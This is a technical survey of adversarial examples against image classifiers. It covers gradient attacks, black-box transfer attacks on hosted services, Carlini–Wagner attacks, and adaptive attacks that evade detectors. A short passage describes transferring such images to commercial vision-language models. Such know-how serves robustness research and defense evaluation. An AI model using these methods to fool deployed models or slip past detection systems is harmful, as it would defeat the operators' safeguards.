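# Adversarial Attacks and Defenses after the Fast Gradient Sign Method

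## 2014 to 2016: from one-step attacks to iterative, printed and transferred ones

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. A person sees little or no difference between the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier gives the copy a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013, partly as a security problem and partly because they show that a network with excellent test scores may rely on quite different features than people do. In much of the literature, one group proposes a way to make classifiers resistant, another finds an attack that still works, and researchers then argue about whether the original test was strong enough.

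### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

An image classifier turns pixel values into a list of probabilities, one for each class. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability and large when it does not. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training program finds which way to adjust the weights by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to them, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly.

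An attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gradient shows whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss. Computing it takes only one pass of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients.

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change any pixel, because otherwise the attacker could swap in a different picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers measure ε in those steps, so 8 steps is about 0.031 of the full range. Researchers also state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs.

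### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the cheapest useful recipe for a white-box attacker, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct class, J the loss and ∇ₓ J its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every pixel moves once, by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss.

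The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) came out of an argument about linearity. Suppose a model only multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the products. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the total shifts by about 0.8 for an image of 784 pixels and by 150 for a colour photograph with 150,000 values. Designers of neural networks had chosen components that behave almost linearly because these make training easier, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this alone left networks open to attack. On MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, FGSM changed pixels by up to a quarter of their range and made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered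 digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a photograph of a panda, a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label.

The gradient describes the loss only near the point where one computes it, however, and over a jump of the full budget the loss can bend. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, dealt with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

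xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)) )

Clipping limits each pixel's total change to ε and keeps its value between 0 and 255. They set the step size α to 1 and the number of iterations to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), which gives 5 for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. This rough rule allowed enough steps for a pixel to reach the ε limit while keeping the computation manageable. The attack later known as projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure, usually started from a random point within ε of the original image.

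A case with only two pixels shows what the extra steps buy. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, let the loss be u + 2v − uv, and let ε = 4. The gradient is (1 − v, 2 − u), which at the start equals (1, 2). Both signs are positive, so FGSM jumps straight to (4, 4). The loss there is 4 + 8 − 16 = −4, lower than the 0 it started from, and the attack has made matters worse for the attacker. BIM takes a different route:

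| Step | Change (u, v) | Loss | Gradient at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 6 | (−2, 2) |
| 4 | (−1, 4) | 11 | (−3, 3) |
| 5 | (−2, 4) | 14 | (−3, 4) |

After the second step, the first pixel's value u starts to decrease, because v is now high enough that increasing u would lower the loss. The fifth step would raise v to 5, but clipping keeps it at 4. Two more steps would reach the corner (−4, 4), where the loss is 20, so the rule for the number of iterations can end the attack before it reaches the best available point.

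Both attacks only push the image away from its correct class, and on ImageNet, a photograph collection with a great many classes, the result can be as dull as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a variant that aims at a particular wrong answer. The least-likely-class method looks up the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, and then takes the same small clipped steps *down* the loss for that class:

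xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y_LL)) )

where y_LL is the least likely class. A dog might then become an aeroplane.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Google's Inception v3 classifier. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest perturbation budgets (ε), but raising the budget hardly increased the damage until ε passed 32, when the noise was beginning to spoil the picture. BIM did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48, and the least-likely-class method fooled the classifier on most images at quite small budgets. Iterative attacks are more effective as long as the attacker can give the altered file directly to the model.

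### Printed photographs

An attacker who shows a printed picture to a robot's or phone's camera can't control the exact pixel values the camera records. To find out how much this matters, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an ordinary office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone under normal indoor light, and used codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures automatically. They then fed the cropped pictures back to Inception v3. They used 102 images for each combination of attack and budget, and did not adapt the attacks to the camera.

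Their measure was the destruction rate. It counts only images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when adversarial, and gives the share of these that the classifier gets right again after printing and photographing. A high destruction rate is thus bad news for the attacker. The results at ε = 16, judged by the classifier's top answer (top-1), were these:

| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, prefiltered images |
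|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The first three columns of figures come from randomly chosen images. Printing the images reversed the ranking of the three attacks. The least-likely-class method had reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero on the digital files, but it was the weakest of the three after printing. The one-step attack lost almost none of its effectiveness.

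Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the kind of change each attack makes. FGSM shifts every pixel by the full budget, producing a coarse pattern that survives some blurring. The iterative attacks find finer patterns whose effect depends on exact relations between pixels. In the two-pixel example, camera blur that averages the pixels turns BIM's (−2, 4) into (1, 1) and cuts the loss from 14 to 2, but leaves a uniform shift such as (4, 4) unchanged. Tests with simulated distortions were consistent with this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

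For the prefiltered images, the experimenters kept only cases in which the attack had already worked on the file and the classifier gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8. These images survived printing better than random ones when made with FGSM but, surprisingly, worse when made with either iterative attack. The suggested explanation is that an iterative attack reaches very high confidence by fitting the pixels closely to one another, and printing destroys that fit. The samples are small (only about fifty images can have counted towards FGSM's 12.5%), so no single gap deserves much weight, but the same reversal appeared at all four budgets tested, from 2 to 16. It seems that an attacker should not choose an image to print simply because it scores best on screen. Later attackers addressed the problem by optimizing over many simulated views at once, a technique known as expectation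 over transformation.

### Attacking a model from outside

Kurakin and colleagues also pointed a phone running a different classification app at some of their printouts. The app misclassified them too, although the researchers had not used its model to make the images. Adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had measured transfer before FGSM existed. They split the MNIST training digits into two halves with no image in common, trained networks on each, and made adversarial examples with the smallest change that would fool one of them. A network with the same design but trained on the other half misread only 5.9% of these. When they enlarged the changes by some 40% on average, that figure rose to 43%, and a differently designed network trained on the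 same half as the first misread 98%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%. Transfer therefore depends heavily on how much larger the attacker makes the change than is needed to fool the first model.

A black-box attacker can exploit this by training a substitute model to imitate the target, attacking the substitute with full knowledge of its weights, and sending the results to the target. Training the substitute requires data, and Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to get it with few initial images and only the target's labels, not its probabilities. The attacker collects perhaps a hundred suitable images, asks the target to label them, and trains a first, poor substitute. The attacker then expands the set by Jacobian-based data augmentation. The Jacobian is a table of how each of the substitute's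 outputs responds to each pixel. For every image in the set, the attacker takes the row for the label that the target gave, shifts each pixel by a fixed amount (0.1 of the range) according to the sign of its entry, and adds the shifted copy to the set. The target labels the new copies, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the cycle repeats. This concentrates queries where the substitute's output is changing, because they reveal most there about the target's decision boundary, the line at which its answer switches from one class to another. The researchers also tried random noise images, but these taught the substitute nothing useful.

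They tried it on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them without revealing its design. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, they produced adversarial digits that the hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the time. Starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, they reached 78.72%, although that substitute recognized only 67% of ordinary test digits. The attack evidently doesn't require an accurate substitute. They judged that the substitute's architecture also mattered little, though transfer rates in one comparison ranged from 43% to 76%, with the largest drop when they removed the convolutional layers that image networks normally use.

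The drawback is the number of queries, because each round doubles the set. A hundred images become 800 after three rounds and 102,400 after ten, which a paid service would bill for and might well notice. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced the number with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. After the first three rounds they extended only 400 randomly drawn images per round, so ten rounds took 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries. They also reversed the direction of the pixel shift every few rounds, which made the substitutes agree with their targets more often.

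Their best-known result, against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, showed that hiding a model's weights does not protect it. With 800 queries and a logistic regression (a linear model with probabilities as output) as the substitute, they made the Amazon model misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits and the Google model 88.94%. These runs did not use reservoir sampling. The runs that did took 2,000 queries and reached 95.83% for Amazon and 97.72% for Google with the same type of substitute. The researchers had trained both target models themselves on MNIST, through their own accounts. The budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77 steps out of 255. Digits tolerate such large changes because they are nearly black and white, but this was almost five times the largest budget in the photograph experiment. Amazon's documentation also described its model as a logistic regression, which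 is about the easiest target there is.

The same study also measured transfer within and between types of model. For each type, Papernot and colleagues trained five models on separate portions of MNIST and tested each on adversarial examples made for the others. Logistic regressions misclassified more than 94% of one another's examples, and neural networks at least 49%. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were less vulnerable. Transfer between types varied much more. Decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of examples made for other types of model, but neural networks only between 0.82% and 38.27%. A committee of five different models, voting by majority, still misclassified up to 44.14%. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the attack on decision trees made far smaller changes than the other attacks, so its examples were less likely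 to transfer. Even so, neural networks were clearly harder targets for an attacker who had guessed the wrong type of model.

Yanpei Liu and colleagues, whose work the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) summarizes, found on ImageNet that adversarial examples meant to cause any error transferred between models far more readily than those aimed at a chosen class. To improve targeted transfer, they attacked several models at once, reasoning that a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

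### Why adversarial examples transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that linearity also explained transfer, because if networks behave almost linearly and learn similar weights from similar data, one direction of change will hurt them all. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how many such directions different models share. It searched for as many mutually perpendicular directions as possible that each raise the loss enough to cause an error. If each direction needs only a fraction *a* of the gradient's effect on the loss, about 1/*a*² such directions exist, so a requirement of 15% gives about 44. For two fully connected MNIST networks, about 44 directions per image fooled the first network, and about 25 of those also fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the first and only about 2 of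 them transferred.

They also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. An image moved in an adversarial direction typically crossed the first model's boundary after a distance of 1.64 and the second model's within another 0.32. The attack allowed a total distance of 5. An attacker who overshoots the first boundary slightly therefore crosses both, which fits the jump that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their changes.

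Two models can be equally fragile and still not share adversarial examples if they have learned to use different features of the image. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with images of 3s and 7s. They added a mark to two central pixels, with values of opposite sign in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this mark, but a quadratic model can rely on it completely. Both models remained easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not work on the other.

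Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, based their explanation on this last point. They treat a feature as any function f of the image x and measure how well it agrees with the label y (here +1 or −1). A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can flip it with a permitted change. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Since the non-robust ones are real patterns in the data, separately trained networks tend to pick up the same ones, and an attack that flips them in one network flips them in the others.

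In their main experiment, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a dog with an imperceptible change might be labelled a cat. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. Because the wrong classes were chosen at random, the alterations could have added slight visible traces of the new class that helped the network. To address this, they also ran a version in which all images from the same class were changed to the same wrong class, so that whatever a person can see in them points consistently to the wrong answer. That network still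 scored 43.7%. The changes that fool networks must therefore carry real information about the classes.

The evidence for the link to transfer comes from a smaller test. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images and found that the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. A correlation across only five architectures is limited evidence, but Preetum Nakkiran's work gives it some support. He constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer and found that a network learns nothing general from them. His result also shows that non-robust features cannot explain every adversarial example, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Rival accounts have continued to appear, including *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

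Transfer still works on current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested commercial vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They used an existing algorithm, PGD, and followed Liu and colleagues' ten-year-old proposal to attack several publicly available image models at once. The commercial models often described something other than what a person would see. Success varied widely by model and task, and hiding the right answer was again easier than producing a chosen wrong one. The attack worked less well on images with prominent text because the models could often still read the words, and a careful viewer could sometimes spot traces of the change. Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with other recent work, noting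 that images that make a model misrecognize what they show transfer fairly consistently, while images meant to make a model break its rules transfer unreliably. They attribute the difference to low-level visual representations that many models share.

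## 2016 to 2017: the Carlini–Wagner attacks and the failure of defensive distillation

By 2016 attackers could get a useful gradient from a model's own weights or from a substitute model, and few defenses worked well. One of the two most successful was defensive distillation, which changes how a network is trained but not its architecture. In its first tests it cut the success rate of a strong attack from over 95% to less than 0.5%. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner at Berkeley had shown that it gave almost no protection.

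### Logits, softmax and temperature

Just before its final step, a classifier has a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

Here Z(x)ᵢ is the logit of class i for image x, and F(x)ᵢ is its probability. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes whose logits differ by 3, the less likely class has a probability of about 4.7% at T = 1 and about 49% at T = 100.

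Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a small one on its outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defense:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
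2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, using the soft labels and the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Training on ordinary labels pushes a network towards complete certainty, even about an untidy handwritten 7. Papernot and colleagues expected training on soft labels to produce a smoother function, whose output would change less when the image changed slightly.

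Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels, choosing those that most raise the target class's score relative to the others. On MNIST, where JSMA could change up to 112 of a digit's 784 pixels, it produced the chosen wrong class in 95.89% of attempts on an ordinary network and 0.45% on one distilled at temperature T = 100. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also shrank the gradients. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images before distillation. They took this as evidence of smoothness. They also argued that the defense would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model.

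### Why the older attacks failed

Two short papers from July 2016 reached opposite conclusions about defensive distillation. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, extended the tests to FGSM and found that distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified JSMA and made a distilled network classify 96.4% of digits as the attacker's chosen class, changing about 36 pixels in each.

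Both results are sound, and the size of the logits explains most of the difference. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. The logits remain large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values (their L1 norm) averaged 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

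In the two-class example, a gap of 3 becomes a gap of 300, and the runner-up's probability drops from 4.7% to about 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is minus the runner-up's probability times the gradient of the gap, so it becomes zero too. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which is largest, so the decision boundary and the adversarial examples on its far side stay where they were.

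In their black-box study, Papernot and colleagues had already named this kind of problem gradient masking, in which attackers lose the useful gradient but adversarial examples still exist. They found that FGSM examples made on an undistilled substitute fooled distilled networks at every temperature they tried. The obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner study in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* are one form of gradient masking.

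JSMA in its original form fails for another reason. It works on the logits and treats every change in them as equally important. It will reject a pixel that adds 10 to the target's logit if the same pixel adds 15 to the logit of a very unlikely class, and larger logits make such mistakes worse. Carlini and Wagner used the softmax output instead and divided the logits by T first, which restored the gradients. Their modified attack, which they had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network. The same division did not make FGSM effective, and they could not explain why. Papernot and McDaniel's result therefore stands, but it concerns FGSM, which was designed for speed.

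### The Carlini–Wagner attacks

FGSM and BIM raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed perturbation budget. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) looked for the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose a particular wrong class t. They measured this change, or distortion, in three ways, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. L0 is the number of changed pixels. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, which is what the budget in FGSM and BIM limits.

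Their L2 attack searches for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 distance and

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term inside the outer brackets is the logit gap, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If those logits are 5 and 2, the gap is 3. The gap becomes negative once the target takes the lead. With the confidence parameter κ set to 0, f then stays at zero, and the attack can improve its objective only by making the change to the input smaller. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target leads by 20.

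The constant c sets the weight given to changing the label relative to keeping the distance small. Suppose the logit gap is 3 and changing a single pixel reduces it by 10 per unit, so that a change of 0.3 closes it. Minimizing δ² + c(3 − 10δ) gives δ = 5c. With c = 0.04 the change is 0.2, which is too small, and with c = 0.06 it reaches 0.3. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works. If the logits are multiplied by 100, as they are in distillation, the gap becomes 300 and falls by 1,000 per unit. The search then settles on c = 0.0006, and the necessary change is still 0.3.

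The altered image must also have valid pixel values. Clipping them after each step interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck where its gradient is zero. The L2 attack avoids both problems by optimizing a new variable w for each pixel and setting

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is. The attack also starts from several random points near the image to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution. Finally, it rounds each pixel to a multiple of 1/255.

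Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap after comparing seven objectives, which varied by a factor of three in the quality of the adversarial examples they produced. On MNIST, cross-entropy (the usual training loss) always succeeded but needed an average distortion of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit gap. Three objectives built on the softmax probabilities succeeded only about half the time. A single value of c has to balance the objective against distance throughout the search. For cross-entropy, they reported an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, and the search moves towards any change of label regardless of distance. Logits change almost linearly along the way, so a single c can keep the objective and distance in balance.

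The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. The L∞ attack replaces the squared distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

### Results on distilled networks

All three attacks found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on ordinary and distilled networks alike. These are the average distortions when the target class was chosen at random:

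| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation nearly doubled the L2 distortion needed on CIFAR-10, but a distortion of 0.60 spread over a whole colour image is still very hard to see. On MNIST, temperature had almost no correlation with the distortion the L2 attack needed (−0.05 between T = 1 and T = 100), although it had seemed important.

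The new attacks also did better on undefended networks. JSMA needed about three times as many pixels on MNIST as the L0 attack, while BIM came close to the L∞ attack, with a distortion of 0.19 against 0.16. The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than their predecessors, but took no more than a few minutes per image. The L2 attack became a standard test, and *TabAttackBench* (2025) includes it for tabular data. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and none matched the best known result in every case.

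Carlini and Wagner then broke distillation a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, with the confidence parameter κ set between 0 and 40, and tested them on a second network that was either ordinary or distilled. Between two ordinary networks, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. Reaching a similar rate against a distilled network took κ = 40, so an attacker could overcome the added difficulty by raising κ. They recommended testing any new defense this way, because the attack works even when the defense blocks gradients completely. The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which relies only on the model's final decisions, also defeated distillation.

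In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defense by transferring adversarial examples from another model or by exploiting its gradient masking. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1. It runs the first network many times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network learns to assign part of the probability for uncertain images to an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, the only dataset they tried, this stopped many attacks that used small changes and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but an optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings.

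### Ten detectors

An outlier class makes the defender's task less demanding, because the model only has to detect and reject an adversarial example rather than classify it correctly. Several groups had built detectors on this idea, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such defenses from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

Three of the detectors use a neural network trained to recognize adversarial images. One adds a class for them to the classifier, one uses a separate yes-or-no network, and one uses a network that takes the classifier's inner layers as input. Three others use principal component analysis, which describes data as a sum of patterns ordered by how much the training data vary along them. Adversarial digits had seemed to put unusual weight on the least important patterns. Two are statistical. One tests whether a whole batch of images could come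 from the same source as natural ones, and the other tests whether an image's values in the last hidden layer lie close to those of training images with the same label. The remaining two check whether the classifier's answer stays the same under dropout or a slight blur.

Some detectors failed against the ordinary L2 attack, which was not designed to evade them. The inner-layer detector had caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but it caught 81% of the L2 attack's examples and also rejected 28% of natural images. The batch test did not flag the set of 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The unusual patterns in adversarial digits came from MNIST's borders, which are almost always black until an attack changes them, and this difference from natural images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

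For the others, Carlini and Wagner wrote adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense using knowledge of how it works. Against the separate network, they combined the classifier and detector into a single function with an eleventh class, whose logit is (D + 1) times the largest ordinary logit. D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. If the largest ordinary logit is 8, D = 0.5 gives the eleventh class a logit of 12, making it the predicted class, while D = −0.5 gives it only 4, so the prediction is an ordinary class. Any image that this function puts in the target class is therefore also put there by the classifier and passes the detector. Against the hidden-layer test, they added a penalty that drops to zero once the image looks more typical than half the training images. Blurring is equivalent to adding a layer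 at the front of the network, so they attacked the blur and the classifier together, which took no more distortion than attacking the network without the blur.

Dropout was the hardest to beat. A combined function like the one above failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. It computes its uncertainty from softmax probabilities, so once again no single value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner then added up the logit-gap objective over many copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. The average L2 distortions needed to evade five of the detectors were:

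| Detector | MNIST (2.05 without a detector) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional class | 2.26 | less than 5% higher |
| Separate network | 2.31 | less than 5% higher |
| Inner layers | not designed for MNIST | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Hidden-layer statistics | 3.81 | ineffective without any adaptation |
| Dropout | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times higher |

On MNIST, evading the last two detectors required changes that a person might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images still looked like the originals, even with dropout. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they did not completely break. An attacker who cannot predict which units will be off has to find a change that works on many networks at once, which is about as hard as attacking a model without access to its internals.

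Carlini and Wagner asked researchers who propose a defense to attack it themselves with full knowledge of how it works, to report how many natural images it rejects, and to test it on more than MNIST. Most of the papers they examined had done none of these things.

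## 2017 onward: adversarial training with PGD and what it has achieved

Adversarial training means attacking a network during training and teaching it to classify the altered images correctly. Early versions used FGSM, which needs only one gradient per attack, but the resulting networks resisted one-step attacks and little else. Training on PGD examples takes far more computation and gives stronger protection, which later, more powerful attacks have only slightly reduced.

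### Why one-step training failed

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on ImageNet and replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial versions. For their main results, they generated these versions with a one-step form of the least-likely-class method. At ε = 16, accuracy on one-step adversarial images rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Against the iterative least-likely-class method, however, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, barely above an ordinary network's 0.7%.

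A network trained with FGSM correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They explained that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and a single step makes such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even then, so their explanation is probably incomplete. Its measurements suggest that after one-step training, a small move in the attack's direction can lower the loss.

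Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a more general fault. A network can reach a low loss on FGSM images without becoming robust if its loss surface curves sharply around each image, because the gradient there no longer points towards damaging changes. They tested for this by attacking the network from Kurakin's study with a budget of 16. The usual one-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%. The error rate rose to 64.8% when they first moved every pixel by 8 in a random direction and used the rest of the budget for a gradient step. Two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was less useful to an attacker than a random direction. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does early in training, but that PGD raises it more later.

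As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training could not distort. For Inception v3, this cut the worst error rate on transferred adversarial examples from 40.8% to 33.4%, but it did not stop iterative white-box attacks.

### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

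min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss. S is the set of allowed changes δ, for example all those that move no pixel by more than ε, and E is the average over the data. In the inner problem, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The defender then solves the outer problem by finding the weights that minimize this worst-case loss on average. If the worst-case loss for an image is small enough, no allowed change can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

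For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. For example, a classifier with two features and weights (3, −1) labels an input "positive" when the weighted sum is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.4) has a sum of 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and "positive" is correct, so its margin is 1.1. The worst change lowers the first feature and raises the second, each by the full budget ε, which reduces the margin by 3ε + ε = 4ε. A budget of 0.2 cuts the margin to 0.3, and a budget of 0.3 cuts it to −0.1, which flips the label. Weights of (2, 0) would be better for the outer problem, because the clean margin is only slightly smaller, at 1.0, and a budget of 0.3 still leaves a margin of 0.4.

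A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner problem with PGD. Their training loop for CIFAR-10 was:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within ε = 8 of the original.
2. Take seven steps of size 2 along the sign of the gradient, clipping the total change to 8 after each.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels, and update the weights once.
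4. Repeat with the next batch. When an image comes round again, its attack starts from a new random point.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With seven attack steps per update, training therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

### Danskin's theorem

The training loop treats the attacked image as fixed when it updates the weights, although changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights and exactly one change δ to the image maximizes it, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that δ.

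Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, make the loss non-differentiable at some points. PGD also finds only local maxima, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that the gradient can be zero at a point that is not the true maximum, which would stall training.

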